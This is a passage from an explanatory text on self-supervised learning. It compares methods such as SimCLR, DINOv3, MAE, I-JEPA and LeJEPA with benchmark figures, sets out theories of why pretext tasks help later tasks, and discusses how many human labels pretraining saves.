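The choice of alterations matters as much as the loss. When Chen and colleagues used a single kind of alteration, the network could match the pairs almost perfectly but still learned poor representations. They suspected it was matching colours, because two crops of one photograph usually share a range of colours that is enough to tell it from other photographs. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. They measured the effect with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted on top of the unchanged network, as in the X-ray example. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, stronger colour distortion raised the probe's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a supervised network from 77.0% to 75.7%.

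SimCLR at first needed more resources to match supervised learning. With the same network and alterations, and roughly 100 passes over the images, its probe reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for supervised training. Larger networks and longer training raised its accuracy to 76.5%, the level of a standard supervised network.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation needs no negatives. It uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output for a different view of the same image. Gradients adjust only the student. The teacher follows slowly, as a moving average of the student's parameters:

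$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

DINOv3 uses $m = 0.999$. If the student stopped changing, the teacher would need about 690 steps to close half the distance.

BYOL, from 2020, made this approach well known. It trains the student to predict the teacher's vector directly. DINO, from 2021, has both networks spread each view over a large set of slots, called prototypes, much as a classifier spreads an image over classes, except that nobody has said what the slots mean. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, write the teacher's output and the loss in this form:

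$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_t - c}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad L = -\sum_k p_{t,k} \ln p_{s,k}$$

Here $h_t$ holds the teacher's scores for the slots, $p_s$ is the student's output, and softmax is the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. The vector $c$ is a running average of the teacher's scores over many images, and subtracting it is called centring.

Suppose the teacher scores each image on two slots, giving image A scores of 5 and 1 and image B scores of 5 and 3. Both images score highest on the first slot, which is a step towards collapse. Centring subtracts each slot's average score, here 5 and 2, so a slot that scores highly for every image loses its advantage. A's scores become 0 and −1, and B's become 0 and 1, so B now scores highest on the second slot.

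Centring alone could flatten the output until every slot had the same probability, which would be another form of collapse. A low temperature $\tau_t$ counteracts this. At a temperature of 1, image A's probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, but at 0.1 the first rises above 0.999.

These precautions work in practice, but Balestriero and LeCun complain that they lack guarantees and depend on careful tuning.

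### Masked reconstruction

MAE, short for masked autoencoder, stays closest to BERT. It uses a vision transformer (ViT), a network that reads an image as a sequence of patches in the way a language model reads tokens. The program hides some of the patches, and the model reconstructs their pixels from the visible ones:

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \| x_i - \hat{x}_i \|^2$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of a patch and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones. MAE needs no teacher or negatives, because its targets are the original pixels. As Balestriero and LeCun point out, a model can't restore an image from a representation that is the same for every image.

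The drawback is that training rewards the model for predicting texture and shading as much as for recognising objects. Dai and colleagues compared methods that had all learned from ImageNet without its labels. In one test, they gave each image the class of its nearest neighbours in representation space, with no further training. MAE scored 18.4% and DINO 76.1%, with networks of the same size and the same number of passes over the data. That test suits DINO, which trains for similarity between images. MAE does better when developers then train the whole network for a task, and Siméoni and colleagues describe it as a strong starting point for fine-tuning.

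### Prediction in representation space

I-JEPA also hides parts of an image, but it predicts their representations instead of their pixels. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, and an embedding is another word for a representation. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \big\| g\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{visible}}),\, i\big) - \bar f(x)_i \big\|^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network in training, $g$ is a predictor that receives the position of the hidden patch, and $\bar f$ is a slowly moving teacher that sees the whole image. If the hidden patch shows grass, the predictor only has to get the representation of grass right. The exact position of each blade matters only if the teacher's representation records it.

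The target now comes from a network again, so collapse is possible. I-JEPA guards against it in much the same way as self-distillation, with a teacher whose weights follow the student's and which receives no gradients. It scored 71.4% in the nearest-neighbour test, far above MAE, but its network was much larger, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

V-JEPA 2 applies the idea to video, where the hidden part can extend over time as well as space. Siméoni and colleagues compared it with their DINOv3, which they trained only on still images and ran on each frame separately. On Something-Something V2, a test that depends on motion, V-JEPA 2 classified 73.8% of clips correctly and DINOv3 70.1%. On Kinetics-400, where the objects in view are often enough to classify the clip, V-JEPA 2 reached 83.3% and DINOv3 87.8%. A model of this kind can also take an action as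 input, such as a robot's movement, and predict the representation of what follows.

### DINOv3

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, combines several of these methods in a model with 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as its predecessor, DINOv2. Its loss has three parts. The first comes from DINO. The teacher receives two large crops of each image. The student also receives eight small crops, from which it learns to match the teacher's output. The second part trains the student to predict the teacher's output for each patch hidden from the student. The third, which has a small weight, pushes the representations in a batch apart. DINOv3 also replaces centring with a procedure that balances the use of the slots across a batch.

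The DINOv3 team started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. DINOv2 turned each image into a representation, and an algorithm grouped the representations into clusters, then grouped those into larger clusters, over five levels. Drawing evenly from the clusters gave 1.689 billion images, in which rare subjects made up a larger share than in the raw pool. The team added images that resembled those in chosen benchmark datasets, and the whole of some public datasets. One training batch in ten came from ImageNet alone. Training did not use ImageNet's labels, but people had chosen and sorted the photographs in it.

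In shorter trial runs, training on the selected mixture instead of the raw pool raised accuracy at identifying plants and animals in the iNaturalist 2021 dataset from 70.1% to 87.0%. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 84.8% to 87.2%.

The main run took a million steps of 4,096 images each and used 61,440 GPU hours. The whole project, including trials, used roughly 9 million GPU hours.

Siméoni and colleagues tested the resulting network without changing it, mostly with linear probes. The table compares it with DINOv2 and two models trained on captioned images, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. On ADE20k, a model must assign every part of a picture to a category such as "wall" or "tree". The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over categories.

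| Test | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a scene into categories (ADE20k) | 55.9 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Error in estimating depth (NYUv2, lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.372 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
| Tracking objects through video (DAVIS) | 83.3 | 76.6 | 62.9 | 49.8 |
| Finding the same landmark (Oxford, hard) | 60.7 | 58.2 | 25.1 | 32.7 |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021, %) | 89.8 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
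| Classes of photograph (ImageNet, %) | 88.4 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Objects in difficult photographs (ObjectNet, %) | 79.0 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Logos (Logo-2K+, %) | 86.0 | 52.9 | not given | 93.2 |

DINOv3 clearly outperforms models trained on captions at tasks that depend on what is at each point of an image. Captions usually describe a picture as a whole, so training on them does little to teach a model where things are. On ordinary classification, DINOv3 performs about as well as those models. It does worse on logos and street signs, which often require reading, probably because it wasn't trained on images paired with text.

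The comparison with supervised models looks similar. The largest supervised model in the study, which has 22 billion parameters and was trained on billions of labelled images, reached 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet under a slightly different test procedure. The team also trained smaller networks to imitate DINOv3 and compared them with supervised networks of the same design. The smallest scored slightly lower than its supervised counterpart on ImageNet with cleaned-up labels (86.6% against 87.3%) but much higher on ADE20k (42.7 against 24.8).

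DINOv3's lead shrinks when developers build a complete system around each model. With a large trained component on top, DINOv3 scored 63.0 on ADE20k, equal to the previous best. On COCO, a benchmark for finding objects, it scored 66.1, while the best rival scored 66.0. But developers had to retrain the rivals' whole networks for the task, whereas they left DINOv3 unchanged, so one copy of it can serve many tasks at once.

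Accuracy was also uneven across the world. In a test that groups images by income, DINOv3 scored 90.9% on the high-income group and 69.6% on the low-income group. DINOv2 had a similar gap.

### Why longer training made some features worse

A vision transformer produces one vector for the whole image, called the class token, and one for each patch. During DINOv3's main training run, classification from the class token kept improving. Segmentation, which uses the patch vectors to divide a scene into categories, got worse after about 200,000 of the million steps and eventually fell below its early level. The patch vectors had grown more like the class token, and the vectors for patches showing unrelated things had grown more like each other.

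Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with a method they call Gram anchoring. They kept a copy of the teacher from early in training, when its patch vectors were still good, and penalised the current student for departing from that copy's pattern of similarities:

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \big\| X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \big\|_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is one of the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the early copy's vectors. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives the similarity between every pair of patches. If the early copy gave a bus wheel and the road a similarity of 0.1 and the student now gives them 0.5, that entry adds 0.16 to the loss. The student's vectors can still change as long as the similarities between them stay the same.

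The team added this loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. In a comparison of settings, the ADE20k score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early copy was given images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. Using a copy from the end of the run made the results worse because its patch vectors had already degraded.

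Gram anchoring restores the earlier pattern but doesn't explain why it decayed, which Dai and colleagues partly explain. The class token combines information from the patches using attention weights, which add up to 1 across the tokens it reads. Dai and colleagues show that the training signal reaching a patch through the class token is proportional to that patch's weight. A patch showing a cat's eye, with a weight of 0.1, gets 100 times as much of this signal as a patch of fur with a weight of 0.001. The model can recognise a cat from its eyes and mouth, so the whole-image loss does little to train the features of the other patches. In a trained DINOv2 model, segmentation errors were concentrated in patches with low weights.

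The student normally learns to predict the teacher's output for each hidden patch. The CODI method replaces this target with a mixture of 90% of the patch output and 10% of the teacher's output for the whole image. With a large network trained on ImageNet, the segmentation score on the Pascal VOC benchmark rose from 78.0 to 80.1, and classification accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.6%. The whole-image share has to stay small, because a smaller network did worse at 50% than with no mixing.

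A control experiment supports this explanation. In a short run, mixing in the whole-image output of the same image raised the segmentation score by 3.8 points, while mixing in the output of a different, random image raised it by only 0.7. Most of the benefit therefore comes from information about the image itself.

Dai and colleagues also report that CODI beats Gram anchoring. When they added each method to the same trained DINOv2 model, the model scored 71.4 on Pascal VOC with CODI and 70.2 with Gram anchoring. A model trained with CODI from the start scored 73.1. But the network was small, and its segmentation score had fallen only from 69.4 to 68.3 during training, so there was little decay for Gram anchoring to reverse. Siméoni and colleagues describe the decay as a problem in networks with more than about 300 million parameters. Nobody has yet shown that CODI prevents it in a network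 as large as DINOv3.

### Should features follow a bell curve?

Negatives, slow teachers and centring all prevent collapse indirectly. Balestriero and LeCun instead asked what distribution the representations should have, and built a loss that enforces it. Their answer is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud in which the representations follow the same bell curve in every direction.

Part of Balestriero and LeCun's argument concerns linear probes. Suppose each representation consists of two numbers, and the probe has the usual penalty on large coefficients. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and the penalty is 1 per example, the probe recovers half of a signal that lies in either number. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 66% of a signal in the first number but only 9% of one in the second. Without the penalty, the uneven variances make the fitted coefficients less reliable,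 with a total variance about five times as high as when the variances are equal. Developers don't know the downstream task in advance, so equal variances are the safest choice. For probes based on nearby examples, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the Gaussian is the unique best shape under certain conditions.

LeJEPA's loss has two terms:

$$L = \frac{1}{nVd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \| u_i^v - m_i \|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}$$

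Here $u_i^v$ is the representation of view $v$ of image $i$, $d$ is its number of dimensions, and $m_i$ is the average representation of the image's views. The first term pulls the views' representations together. The second, SIGReg, projects the batch of representations onto many random lines and measures how far the points on each line depart from a standard bell curve. If they matched the curve on every possible line, the representations would have to follow an isotropic Gaussian. SIGReg heavily penalizes a collapsed network. LeJEPA uses no teacher or negatives, and a single weight, $\lambda$, balances its terms. It reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. Balestriero and LeCun also report that pretraining directly on galaxy images worked better for classifying galaxies than reusing DINOv2 or DINOv3.

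*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) disputes both the test and the target. Das and Chaudhari searched for batches that SIGReg would wrongly accept, and found that 64-dimensional representations could pass while varying in only 48 dimensions. When the representations varied in only 32, SIGReg still accepted 90% of the batches. In a batch of 256 images, the unevenness from 16 missing dimensions is about as large as ordinary random variation. Testing more lines doesn't help, but SIGReg did detect the missing dimensions in a batch of 1,024 images. Real training need not produce such batches, but the researchers also measured trained LeJEPA networks and found that their representations used far fewer dimensions than were available.

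They object that the target conflicts with LeJEPA's own first term. If all views of an image have representations of the same length, $\rho_i$, that term is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Suppose a clear photograph has $D = 0.1$, an ambiguous one has $D = 0.4$, and one of them must have length 1 and the other length 2. Giving the clear photograph the longer vector makes the sum $4 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, while giving it to the ambiguous one makes the sum 1.7. Training therefore shortens the vectors of ambiguous images. These images tend to lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction, which can't happen in an isotropic Gaussian.

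They tested this by splitting the Gaussian requirement into parts. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy. A stricter loss that enforced the right lengths, evenly spread directions and independence between the two reached 80.0%, so enforcing the Gaussian more strictly did help. Dropping only the independence requirement raised accuracy to 81.0%. A refined version, PolarReg, beat VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA, by 1.8 points on the full ImageNet after the same number of passes through the data.

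Das and Chaudhari argue that the case for equal variances holds only for the worst possible task, and that real tasks may favour unequal variances. Their method, PolarReg, gives up the independence of length and direction, but lengths and directions that meet its targets still give nearly equal variance in every direction, so the disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

Neither approach has yet made the older precautions obsolete. Das and Chaudhari's own comparison used networks of the same size and 400 passes over ImageNet. PolarReg scored 76.7%, DINO 78.2%, and iBOT, the source of DINOv3's patch loss, 79.8%. Such scores also depend heavily on how researchers fit the probe. The same MoCo v3 model scores 76.7% in Das and Chaudhari's table and 60.8% in Dai and colleagues'.

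## Why does solving an invented task teach a model anything useful?

Self-supervised networks train on tasks whose answers nobody needs, because they are already in the data. For example, a network might predict a word hidden from a sentence, or judge whether two image crops came from the same photograph. The representations it learns also help with tasks it was not trained to do, such as diagnosing pneumonia or recognising plant species.

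Most explanations share the idea that two parts of an example usually resemble each other because something produced them both, so a model that predicts one part from the other has to infer that common cause. The explanations make different assumptions about the cause, and none of these assumptions holds for every kind of data.

### Two views of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin and two cameras photograph it. The model gets the first picture. A program reduces the second picture to a report of "heads" or "tails", which is right 80% of the time. Nobody records how the coin landed. The pretext task is to predict, from the first picture, the probability that the report is "heads".

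Let $p$ be the probability that the coin shows heads, given the first picture. If the second camera's errors have nothing to do with the first picture, the best possible prediction is

$$\psi = 0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

The model outputs 0.8 for a sharp picture of heads, 0.2 for a sharp picture of tails, and 0.5 for a picture too blurred to read. It has never seen a label, but its output $\psi$ is a rescaled probability of heads, and the straight line $p = (\psi - 0.2)/0.6$ converts it back. A line has only two parameters, so a few labelled tosses should be enough to fit it.

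Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, proved the general version. Let $X_1$ be the visible part of an example, $X_2$ the hidden part and $y$ the label. If the two parts are independent once the label is known, the best prediction of the hidden part is

$$\psi(x_1) = \sum_y P(y \mid x_1)\; \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid y]$$

This is a mixture of the average hidden part for each label, weighted by each label's probability. A linear classifier can recover those probabilities exactly, as long as no label's average is a combination of the others. The number of labelled examples needed then grows with the number of classes rather than the complexity of the network.

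The hidden part has to depend on the label. If the second camera reported heads half the time however the coin landed, $\psi$ would be 0.5 for every picture. A more common problem is a second shared cause. Suppose the first picture also shows a lamp, and whenever the lamp is on, its glare makes the second camera report heads. A sharp picture of tails with the lamp on then gets a prediction of 1, while a sharp picture of heads with the lamp off gets 0.8. The model has partly learned to detect the lamp, and a straight line no longer recovers how the coin landed.

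In real images, many things besides the label link the visible part to the hidden part. If a program hides the front of a building, for example, what was there also depends on the architectural style and the position of the windows. Lee and colleagues extend their result to cover such extra causes, but the number of labels needed then grows with $km$ instead of $k$, where $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the number of values the extra causes can take. Any dependence that remains adds to the error. They concede that exact independence is "rarely satisfied in practice". It does hold in a simple model of text in which every document mixes $k$ topics and each word is drawn independently from the mixture, so one half of a document helps to predict the other only through its topics. That model ignores word order and grammar.

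### Hidden classes

Contrastive learning, which pulls matching views together and pushes other images away, needs a slightly different argument. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the data contain hidden classes, such as "dog" or "tree", and that the two members of each matching pair are drawn independently from the same class.

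Contrastive training then tests whether an image is closer to another member of its class than to a random image. That is already a crude classification test, with a single example standing in for each class. Comparing the image with the average of each class should work at least as well, because averaging removes the peculiarities of single examples. With one negative per pair and unlimited data, this gives

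$$L_{\text{class}} \le \frac{L_{\text{contrast}} - q}{1 - q}$$

Here $L_{\text{contrast}}$ is the contrastive loss, $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average loss on telling two classes apart, and $q$ is the probability that two random images share a class. A network that gives every image the same vector has a loss of 1 on both. With ten equally common classes, $q$ is 0.1, and a contrastive loss of 0.28 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.2.

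The correction for $q$ is needed because some negatives come from the same class as the image they are compared with, and no network can do well on those comparisons. These negatives can even lead training to the wrong network. Arora and colleagues construct small cases in which one available representation separates two classes perfectly, but its vectors also vary a lot in ways unrelated to class. In these cases, the contrastive loss is lower for a network that maps everything to a single point.

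They tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used the class labels to draw the matching pairs, which guaranteed that the assumption held. With five labelled images per class to compute the averages, the contrastive network chose correctly between two classes 90.6% of the time. When it had to choose among all 100, which the theory doesn't cover, it scored 25.0%, compared with 67.3% for a supervised network.

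In practice, each matching pair is two crops of one photograph. They show the same dog on the same lawn, so they are not independent draws from "dog". *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the independence assumption by making the hidden classes narrower, such as one specific type of car. The later task doesn't have to use the same classes. *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2021) describes tasks that merge hidden classes, such as several breeds into "dog", or combine them, such as a breed and a colour into "white golden retriever". But perhaps no class broader than the original photograph would make two crops independent. If every photograph is its own class, the theory doesn't explain what two dogs have in common.

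### Chains of similar images

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) make that point about crops in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, and they drop the independence assumption. They consider a graph whose points are all the altered images that could arise, with a link between any two that a single photograph could produce. Two very different French bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs connects them, each sharing a possible view with the next. Links between dogs and cats are very rare. Training that pulls linked views together therefore pulls the bulldogs into one cluster, even if no training pair contained those two dogs together.

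They prove that minimising a variant of the contrastive loss amounts to spectral clustering, an older method that finds clusters in a graph from its table of links. A linear probe on the resulting representation then has an error of roughly

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate of a classifier that has to name the class from an altered image, so it is small if the alterations rarely make a dog look like a cat. The other quantity, $\rho$, measures how firmly each cluster holds together. If someone cut the graph into more pieces than it has clusters, at least one piece would lose a share $\rho$ or more of its links. Leaving the constants aside, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.1$ give an error of 1%. If the clusters are looser, with $\rho = 0.02$, the figure is 25%. The representation also needs more than twice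 as many dimensions as there are clusters.

Most of the intermediate bulldogs are not in the training set. Two training photographs almost never share an altered version, so a graph of the training images alone would have hardly any links between different photographs. The argument therefore depends on the network generalising to images it has never seen. The full graph is also far too large to compute. HaoChen and colleagues derive bounds on $\rho$ for idealised data, but for real photographs both $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are essentially assumptions.

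### What the alterations leave out

The links in this graph depend on the alterations that the developers choose, and in choosing them the developers assume that certain differences between images don't matter. Suppose the program distorts colours so strongly that a red tomato and a green one can produce the same view. This is harmless if the task is to tell tomatoes from apples by their shape. But if the task is to judge ripeness, a classifier that sees only the altered images can do little better than guess, so $\alpha$ is close to 0.5 and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

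The loss rewards the network for giving the two versions of a tomato the same vector, so it can't teach the network to distinguish their colours. Some information about colour may survive in the representation anyway, because networks rarely discard everything they could, but the loss doesn't reward keeping it.

Leaving the colours alone isn't safe either, because SimCLR's network could then match crops by colour, and it learned little else. No choice of alterations suits every task. In the coin example, the developer could change the lighting at random between the two pictures, so that the lamp in the first picture no longer helped to predict the second camera's report. But that would also remove the reason to represent the lamp, which would be a loss to anyone who later wanted to know whether it was on.

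### Recovering the factors behind an image

These results concern classes, whereas Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask whether a network can recover the quantities that generated an image, such as an object's position or the angle of the light. They study LeJEPA, which trains a network to give matching views similar representations, while pushing the representations as a whole towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

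They assume that the factors themselves are independent and Gaussian, and that the second view changes each of them slightly:

$$z' = c\,z + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\eta$$

where $z$ holds the factors in the first view, $z'$ those in the second, $\eta$ is random noise, and $c$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An unknown process then turns the factors into pixels. Klindt and colleagues prove that LeJEPA's loss reaches its minimum only if the representation is a rotation or mirror image of the true factors. A linear probe could then read off every factor exactly.

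The reason is that bending a factor makes it harder to predict. Any feature that the network computes can be divided into a part that is linear in the factors, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ that add up to 1. The correlation between the feature's values in the two views is

$$w_1 c + w_2 c^2 + w_3 c^3 + \dots \le c$$

With $c = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training favours the linear feature because its correlation is higher.

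A converse proof shows that, among worlds in which independent factors change by a fixed rule plus random noise, only Gaussian factors give this guarantee. In experiments with a simulated two-joint robot arm, the representation matched the joint angles well when they were drawn from a Gaussian, with 95% of the variation explained. When the angles came from the movements of a trained controller, a linear probe recovered only about 80% of the variation in each joint at the best balanced setting, and the angles explained at most half of the variation in the representation. The arm was the same, but the controller's movements covered the arm's possible positions unevenly.

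Nobody knows the true factors behind ordinary photographs, so the team tested whether linear probes could detect factors that people had annotated. LeJEPA scored 67.7%, DINO 58.9% and raw pixels 55.5%. This is consistent with the theory, but a better probe score doesn't establish that a network has recovered the true factors. Klindt and colleagues argue that many factors tend to follow a bell curve because they are sums of small influences, though they admit that this is an argument and not evidence. The exact theorem also doesn't allow for the unused dimensions that Das and Chaudhari found in trained LeJEPA networks. Klindt and colleagues prove that small departures from the theorem's ideal conditions cause only small errors, but the departures described here may not be small.

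### Classification as sentence completion

For language models, the connection between the pretext task and later tasks is easier to see. Take a film review, add the words "This movie is", and look at the model's probabilities for the next word. If "good" is more likely than "boring", the review is probably positive. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, call a classification task natural if a linear classifier can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. For such tasks they prove that

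$$L_{\text{task}} \le r + B\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $r$ is the loss that would remain with perfect next-word probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the model's average loss is above the lowest possible value. $B$ is the size of the weights the classifier needs, which is large when the words that indicate the right label are rare. Adding "This movie is" helps, perhaps because it makes words like "good" and "boring" more likely to come next. $\gamma$ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task's text. If reviews make up a thousandth of the pretraining text, $\gamma$ is about 0.001.

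The guarantee gets much weaker for rare kinds of text. With $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the second term is 0.2 if all the pretraining text consists of reviews, but 6.3 if only a thousandth of it does. A bound of 6.3 is useless, because a classifier that always outputs zero can have a loss of 1. The bound is this loose because it must hold even if the model makes all of its errors on reviews. Saunshi and colleagues show that it improves greatly if the errors are spread evenly, but we can't tell from the average loss alone whether they are.

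They tested the idea on GPT-2, using sentences from film reviews. A linear classifier given the probabilities of at most 30 chosen words labelled 82.6% of the sentences correctly, and 85.4% with an added prompt. Given 768 random mixtures of all the word probabilities, it scored only 67.5%, so the choice of words mattered. But a classifier given the model's own representation scored 87.5%, and the theory doesn't fully explain why it did better. The theory also covers only text classification, so it doesn't explain why next-word prediction helps with arithmetic or translation.

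### Prediction as compression

A broader explanation treats prediction as compression. A language model's probabilities can serve as a code in which a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The length of the code for a whole text is then the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits instead of nats, so reducing the loss shortens the code.

A file of 1,000 bytes might run 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on, starting again at 1 after 255. A model that gives all 256 byte values the same probability needs 8 bits to encode each byte, or 8,000 in total. A model that works out the rule after a few numbers needs perhaps a few dozen bits for those and almost none for the rest. The encoding can be this short only if the model uses the rule that produced the file, or another that gives the same predictions.

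This account assumes that the process behind the data has a much shorter description than the data. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned that assumption into a method of prediction. It gives every possible computer program a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits, so short programs count most. With unlimited computing time, the method could learn any pattern that a computer can produce.

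Real models have limited computing time, and the shortest description may be of little use to them. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The trained network is vastly larger than the short program that generated all of its games, because it stores what AlphaZero learned from playing them. Arora and colleagues repeat a different objection, that a compressor has to preserve every pixel of an image, including details that no later task will need. Compression also gives no bound comparable to theirs on the error in a later task. And a short code doesn't prove that the model has found the true cause, since models sometimes predict well without learning the law behind the data.

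### Learning from generated sequences

If some of what a model learns is general regularities, it should be able to learn them from data unrelated to the real world. Cowsik and colleagues tested this with two small networks, a generator and a learner, which both started from random parameters. The generator writes short computer programs, a simulated machine runs them, and the learner predicts each next byte of their output. Neither network trains on any text, images or sound from the real world.

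The main difficulty was deciding which programs to reward. The team rewarded sequences that would push the learner's parameters in the direction they had moved over the second half of training so far. If the reward had been for sequences that were hard to predict, the generator could have written programs that output random bytes. Under the team's rule, random bytes earn little because they push the parameters in unrelated directions, and sequences the learner has already mastered earn little because they barely push the parameters.

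The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512 of training. The team also drew 164 million programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, as in Solomonoff's scheme. None produced Fibonacci numbers or any of the other recognisable sequences the team looked for, apart from simple arithmetic ones.

The team then measured the learner's loss on real text, images, speech, music and DNA. In most of these domains, the loss fell steadily with longer training and larger networks, following a scaling law with exponents similar to those for training on real data. Training on random programs gave much slower progress. On text and code, sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play, but they worked worse on images, music and speech. The learner could also pick up new rules, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input without any change to its parameters.

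To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues divide the data term of the usual scaling law into two:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D_c^{b}} + \frac{C}{D_u^{g}}$$

Here $D_c$ is the amount of information about particular facts, and $D_u$ is the amount of structure that many kinds of data share, such as copying and repetition. Self-play increases only $D_u$. It can't teach a model that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar, so the model's loss on real text levels off at a higher value than it would after training on real data. The similar exponents mean only that the loss falls at a similar rate.

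The team cautiously takes the result as evidence that shared structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more real data. However, the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and real data had a small influence because the team used the loss on real web text and DNA to choose training settings. Yoav Levine, who supervised the work, calls it "a proof of concept involving small models" in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*. The article also reports that networks pretrained this way learned faster when later trained on real data, which may be the more practical use of the method.

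## Does self-supervised learning remove the need for human labels?

Self-supervised learning removes human labels from pretraining and usually reduces the number that a later task needs. The process still depends on human judgement, because people write the text, choose the data, design the pretext task and evaluate the results.

### What a label costs

People have annotated more than 14 million images for ImageNet by hand, many of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses paid workers for small tasks. Researchers usually train on a subset of 1.28 million images. If a worker needs ten seconds per image, labelling that subset once takes about 3,600 hours. Annotation pays roughly $1 to $50 an hour, according to *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025). Labelling the subset would cost between $3,600 and $180,000 at those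 rates, and more if several people checked each image.

Expert labels are much harder to get. If the radiologist in the X-ray example needs three minutes per film, reading all 10,000 films takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Surgical video takes even longer to label, because a surgeon may have to outline every instrument and organ in a frame. There are also thousands of kinds of operation, many of them rare.

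A program can blank out part of an image and store the missing pixels in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost. But pretraining is expensive, so a hospital saves money mainly when someone else has already pretrained a suitable network.

### ImageNet with 1% of the labels

To measure how many labels pretraining saves, researchers take a fully labelled dataset and hide most of its labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, kept the labels of 12,811 ImageNet images, which is 1% of the total and fewer than 13 per class. In a second set of runs they kept 10%. Their method, SimCLRv2, has three steps:

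1. Pretrain a network on all 1.28 million images without labels, using SimCLR's contrastive loss.
2. Fine-tune it on the labelled images.
3. Let the fine-tuned network estimate the class probabilities of every image, and train a second network, the student, to match them.

The last step resembles pseudo-labelling, but the student learns from all the probabilities instead of only the top class, and without a confidence threshold. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

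| Method | Parameters | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, labelled images only | 24 million | 25.4 | 56.4 |
| FixMatch (semi-supervised) | 24 million | not given | 71.5 |
| SimCLRv2, steps 1 and 2 | 24 million | 57.9 | 68.4 |
| SimCLRv2, steps 1 and 2 | 795 million | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| SimCLRv2, all steps, small student | 24 million | 73.9 | 77.5 |

When Chen and colleagues trained the same small network on every label, it reached 76.6%, slightly less than the student trained with a tenth of the labels.

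Pretraining alone doesn't explain this success. Among networks of the same size, FixMatch beat pretraining followed by fine-tuning, by 71.5% to 68.4%. SimCLRv2 overtook FixMatch by pretraining a much larger network, then training a second network on the first one's estimates for the unlabelled images. In a separate test with 1% of the labels, a small network scored 12.3% when trained only on the labelled images. It scored 68.9% when trained instead on a larger network's estimates for all the images, close to the 70.6% that the larger network scored.

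Network size mattered most when labels were scarce. The largest network was 17 points more accurate than the smallest with 1% of the labels, but only about 4 points more accurate with supervised training on all of them. Chen and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since a large network can easily overfit a few examples. They suspect that larger networks learn more general features, some of which happen to suit the task.

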